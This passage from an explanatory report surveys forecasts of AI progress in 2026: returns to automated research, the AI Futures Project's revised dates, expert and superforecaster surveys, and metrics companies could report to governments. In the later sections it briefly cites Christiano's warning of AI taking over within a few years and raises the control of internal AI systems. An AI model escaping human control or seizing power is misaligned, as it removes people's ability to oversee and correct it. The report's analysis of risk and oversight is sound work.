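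Even a horizon of a work year might not mean that AI can do a year of research. A researcher spends the year on many smaller projects, and much of the skill is in choosing them and learning from the ones that fail. The kind of task matters too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large software projects whose results are easy to check. The August update says that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

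The forecasters therefore tried another method, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, since a speed-up of 1 means no help, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. For example, going from twice as fast to nine times as fast raises the remainder from 1 to 8, which is three doublings. This measures usefulness more directly than a benchmark does, but the speed-up estimates come largely from engineers' own reports.

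### The years after full automation

Chan and colleagues also estimate what would happen once AI does all AI research. They start from a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months and assume that neither chips nor data holds progress back. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields gives a return to research, r, of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

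The table repeats this calculation for lower values of r. It also gives the date of the tenfold pace if full automation arrives in mid-2028 or at the end of 2029, roughly the two dates from the horizon extrapolation.

| r | Doublings of efficiency needed | Time to a tenfold pace | If automated in mid-2028 | If automated at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 8.5 | 17 months | late 2029 | mid-2031 |
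| 1.2 | 16 | 31 months | early 2031 | mid-2032 |
| 1.1 | 33 | 5 years | mid-2033 | end of 2034 |
| 1 or less | – | never | never | never |

If research is automated a year and a half later, the tenfold pace is delayed by the same amount. Lowering r from 1.4 to 1.1 delays it by more than three and a half years, and if r is slightly lower still, progress never reaches that pace. Even the 1.1 row may be too optimistic, because it requires 33 doublings, a gain of nearly ten billion times, and software may not have that much room to improve.

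Suppose someone expects automation in mid-2028 and gives r a 60 percent chance of being 1.4 and a 40 percent chance of being below 1. Their median date for the tenfold pace is late 2029, but that single date hides the 40 percent chance, by their own estimate, that better software alone will never produce that pace.

In practice the two periods overlap. AI already speeds up research while people still do much of it, so feedback can shorten both the period before full automation and the period after it.

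### The AI Futures Project's November revision

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to change their predicted dates within weeks. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

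METR's figures imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the fastest of the group's own forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group used several methods to estimate a new date for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
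| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff have reported. The February date is the least secure, because the forecasters got it by keeping only the small minority of simulated runs in which AI already speeds up progress by 1.7 times, and those runs have the most aggressive assumptions. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. If Anthropic's pace has risen by only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about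 1.2 times and the August forecast would need much less correction.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. They also could not determine why their model had been wrong.

The blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people are reacting to a single report when they should have revised their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

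### Other forecasts in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that progress would be gradual, is now among the most alarmed. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. By superintelligence he meant systems so much better than people at almost everything that people could hardly compete with them or control them. Earlier that month, in the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years. He told the audience that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events supports such numbers, so any figure is a subjective opinion (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

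In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), the board member based part of his case on mathematics, where he argued that AI had brought more advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if AI did the same in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but pointed out that it also attracts more investment. The comparison is also weakened by a difference in testing, since a computer can check a formal proof in full, whereas a new training method may have to run at large scale before anyone knows whether it works.

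AI companies have also given dates. OpenAI's target, which is not a forecast, is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and about 60 percent by the end of 2028.

Panels of forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, in April and May 2026. Its paper, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On the forecasting website Metaculus in July,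 the median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

Further forecasts came out in late November. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent.

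| Forecaster | Month in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Clark | May | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
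| Metaculus | July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Chan and colleagues | September | AI completes months-long AI research projects | mid-2028, tentatively |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November | Much better than people at almost everything | about 1 in 3 within a year |
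| Erdil | November | Better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | about 20% before 2029 |

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of these differences come only from the choice of milestone. The two Metaculus questions attracted similar numbers of forecasters, yet their median dates are more than four years apart. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, 13 years earlier. Their forecasts are closer when both consider the same event happening before 2029, to which Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance and Kokotajlo more than 50. Patel reports that they agreed this was not a huge difference, and that either figure justifies serious preparation.

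The difference in milestones cannot explain the largest gap in the table. AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as demanding a standard in most respects as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional. Yet Lifland's group gives the first a substantial chance before 2028, while the median expert on the panel expects AI to meet the lower standard in 2050. The panel answered before Astra's release and METR's report. It also requires success in every occupation, so a single occupation where AI lags could delay its date. But that delay would have to last two decades to account for the whole gap.

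Forecasters' views about feedback also affect how far apart they place the milestones. If feedback is strong, a superhuman AI researcher soon produces AI that exceeds experts at everything else, so choosing one of these milestones over the other hardly changes the forecast date. If feedback is weak, AI could automate its own research and still need many years to master other work. Forecasters who expect strong feedback therefore tend to give nearly the same date for every milestone, and they disagree with other forecasters most about the hardest ones.

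Agreement among the most alarmed forecasters is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they form a small community and most were responding to the same report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even within this community most people think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

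The *AI 2027* scenario did well at first. *Checking in on AI-2027* concludes that AI developers had essentially fulfilled all its predictions for August 2025 by the end of September, about a month late. It adds that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

The AI Futures Project's dates then moved back and forth. Its December 2025 model had central dates of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own date as "around 2030" (The Independent, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*). By April 2026, his median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, the group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the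 original scenario.

Within a year, the group went from expecting an automated coder in about 2031 to expecting a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a date that moves this far is probably much more uncertain than any one of the published medians suggests.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, called the *AI 2027* scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", but its early success does not support that judgement. Naam's narrower criticism has better support, because OpenAI's agents have become reliable at longer tasks much more slowly than the scenario predicted. So far, the scenario has predicted the overall pace of progress better than how much work AI can do reliably by itself.

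In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Applying the same rule to OpenAI's target, counting from September 2026, gives a date between March 2028 and March 2031. This range is only a rough guide, since a rule that worked for short forecasts may fail for longer ones.

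The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. These results are a good reason to expect some milestones earlier than the panel does, but they don't show that its dates are wrong by twenty years, because the tests AI passed early are mostly ones a program can score.

Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this prediction into a testable claim and argued that it was unlikely to come true.

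Every AI forecast scored so far concerns progress before a possible threshold. Someone who predicted benchmark scores well in 2025 has shown that they understand how AI improves when people direct the research, but nobody has a record of predicting how AI improves once it does the research alone.

### Waiting for clear signs

Yudkowsky and Soares compare waiting until AI exceeds people at every mental task to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon. Hominids took millions of years to get that far, but the rest of the journey took only two days.

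The wider argument for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It* requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. Proof that r is below 1 would make stopping less urgent, but the argument for it would still hold. The same proof would reassure someone who fears AI mainly because it might advance faster than any institution can respond.

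Chan and colleagues take a more conditional position. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and enact them as evidence about risks and benefits emerges. They warn that officials could abuse the power to slow research, for instance by restricting every company except a favoured one, and that delay would postpone benefits such as new medical treatments. They also think AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, well before it does in general, which would give society more time to respond. Olson (2026) points out in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Chan and colleagues regard an intelligence explosion as far from certain.

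Whether to act now or wait for a warning depends on how early the warning would come and how long the response would take. If safeguards take 18 months to build and a clear sign appears six months before the threshold, anyone who waits for it will be a year late. If the sign appears three years ahead, waiting does little harm because there is still time to build the safeguards.

Christiano doubts that the warning will be long enough. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. He also worries that a company that did notice could not safely stop, because somebody might steal a powerful system it was holding back, or the methods for building it. He therefore wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect both.

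One objection to an immediate pause is that people still won't understand what is at stake. Patel chose this objection as the subtitle of the conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil. A pause that begins before the public sees a reason for it might end just when it matters most. But waiting for the public to understand is dangerous if the clearest demonstration of the stakes is an accident with a very powerful system. Zvi argues that a plan should work whether the decisive events come in 2027 or much later.

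### Measurements that could give warning

Most of the useful evidence exists only inside AI companies, which use their newest systems before anyone else sees them. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report a standard set of measurements to governments and independent auditors. Others have suggested additions. The main ones are:

- the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, which would show how close a company is to full automation
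- the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves, since a lasting rise without faster growth in staff or chips would be a sign of strong feedback
- how the company divides its research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers, without which nobody can estimate r well
- how far chips, data, long training runs and tasks that AI cannot do are holding research back
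- generation times, as Ord suggested
- incidents involving AI systems inside the company, and how the company decides to use those systems more widely, which bear on control more than on speed.

Another measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published in November how its models' perplexity after initial training had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is hard to improve by tuning a model to popular benchmarks, but these figures leave out the reinforcement learning that follows initial training and has driven much recent progress. That training could speed up progress without changing the published curve.

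A company could report all of these measurements and still leave outsiders unsure whether it had crossed the threshold, because a feedback loop just below the threshold looks much like one just above it. Trends across several measurements would be more informative. If AI's share of research were rising quickly, generation times were shrinking and each new model added more to research than the last, there would be strong evidence that a threshold was approaching, even before the overall pace changed much.

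Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. Independent access also depends on the companies' own policies, as Mother Jones notes, though Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff the same kind of access as its employees. Four METR researchers took eleven weeks to produce their assessment. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in those eleven weeks as it now does in about two years, so a one-off report would be badly out of date when it appeared. Regular reporting would help only if governments had decided beforehand which results would make them act.
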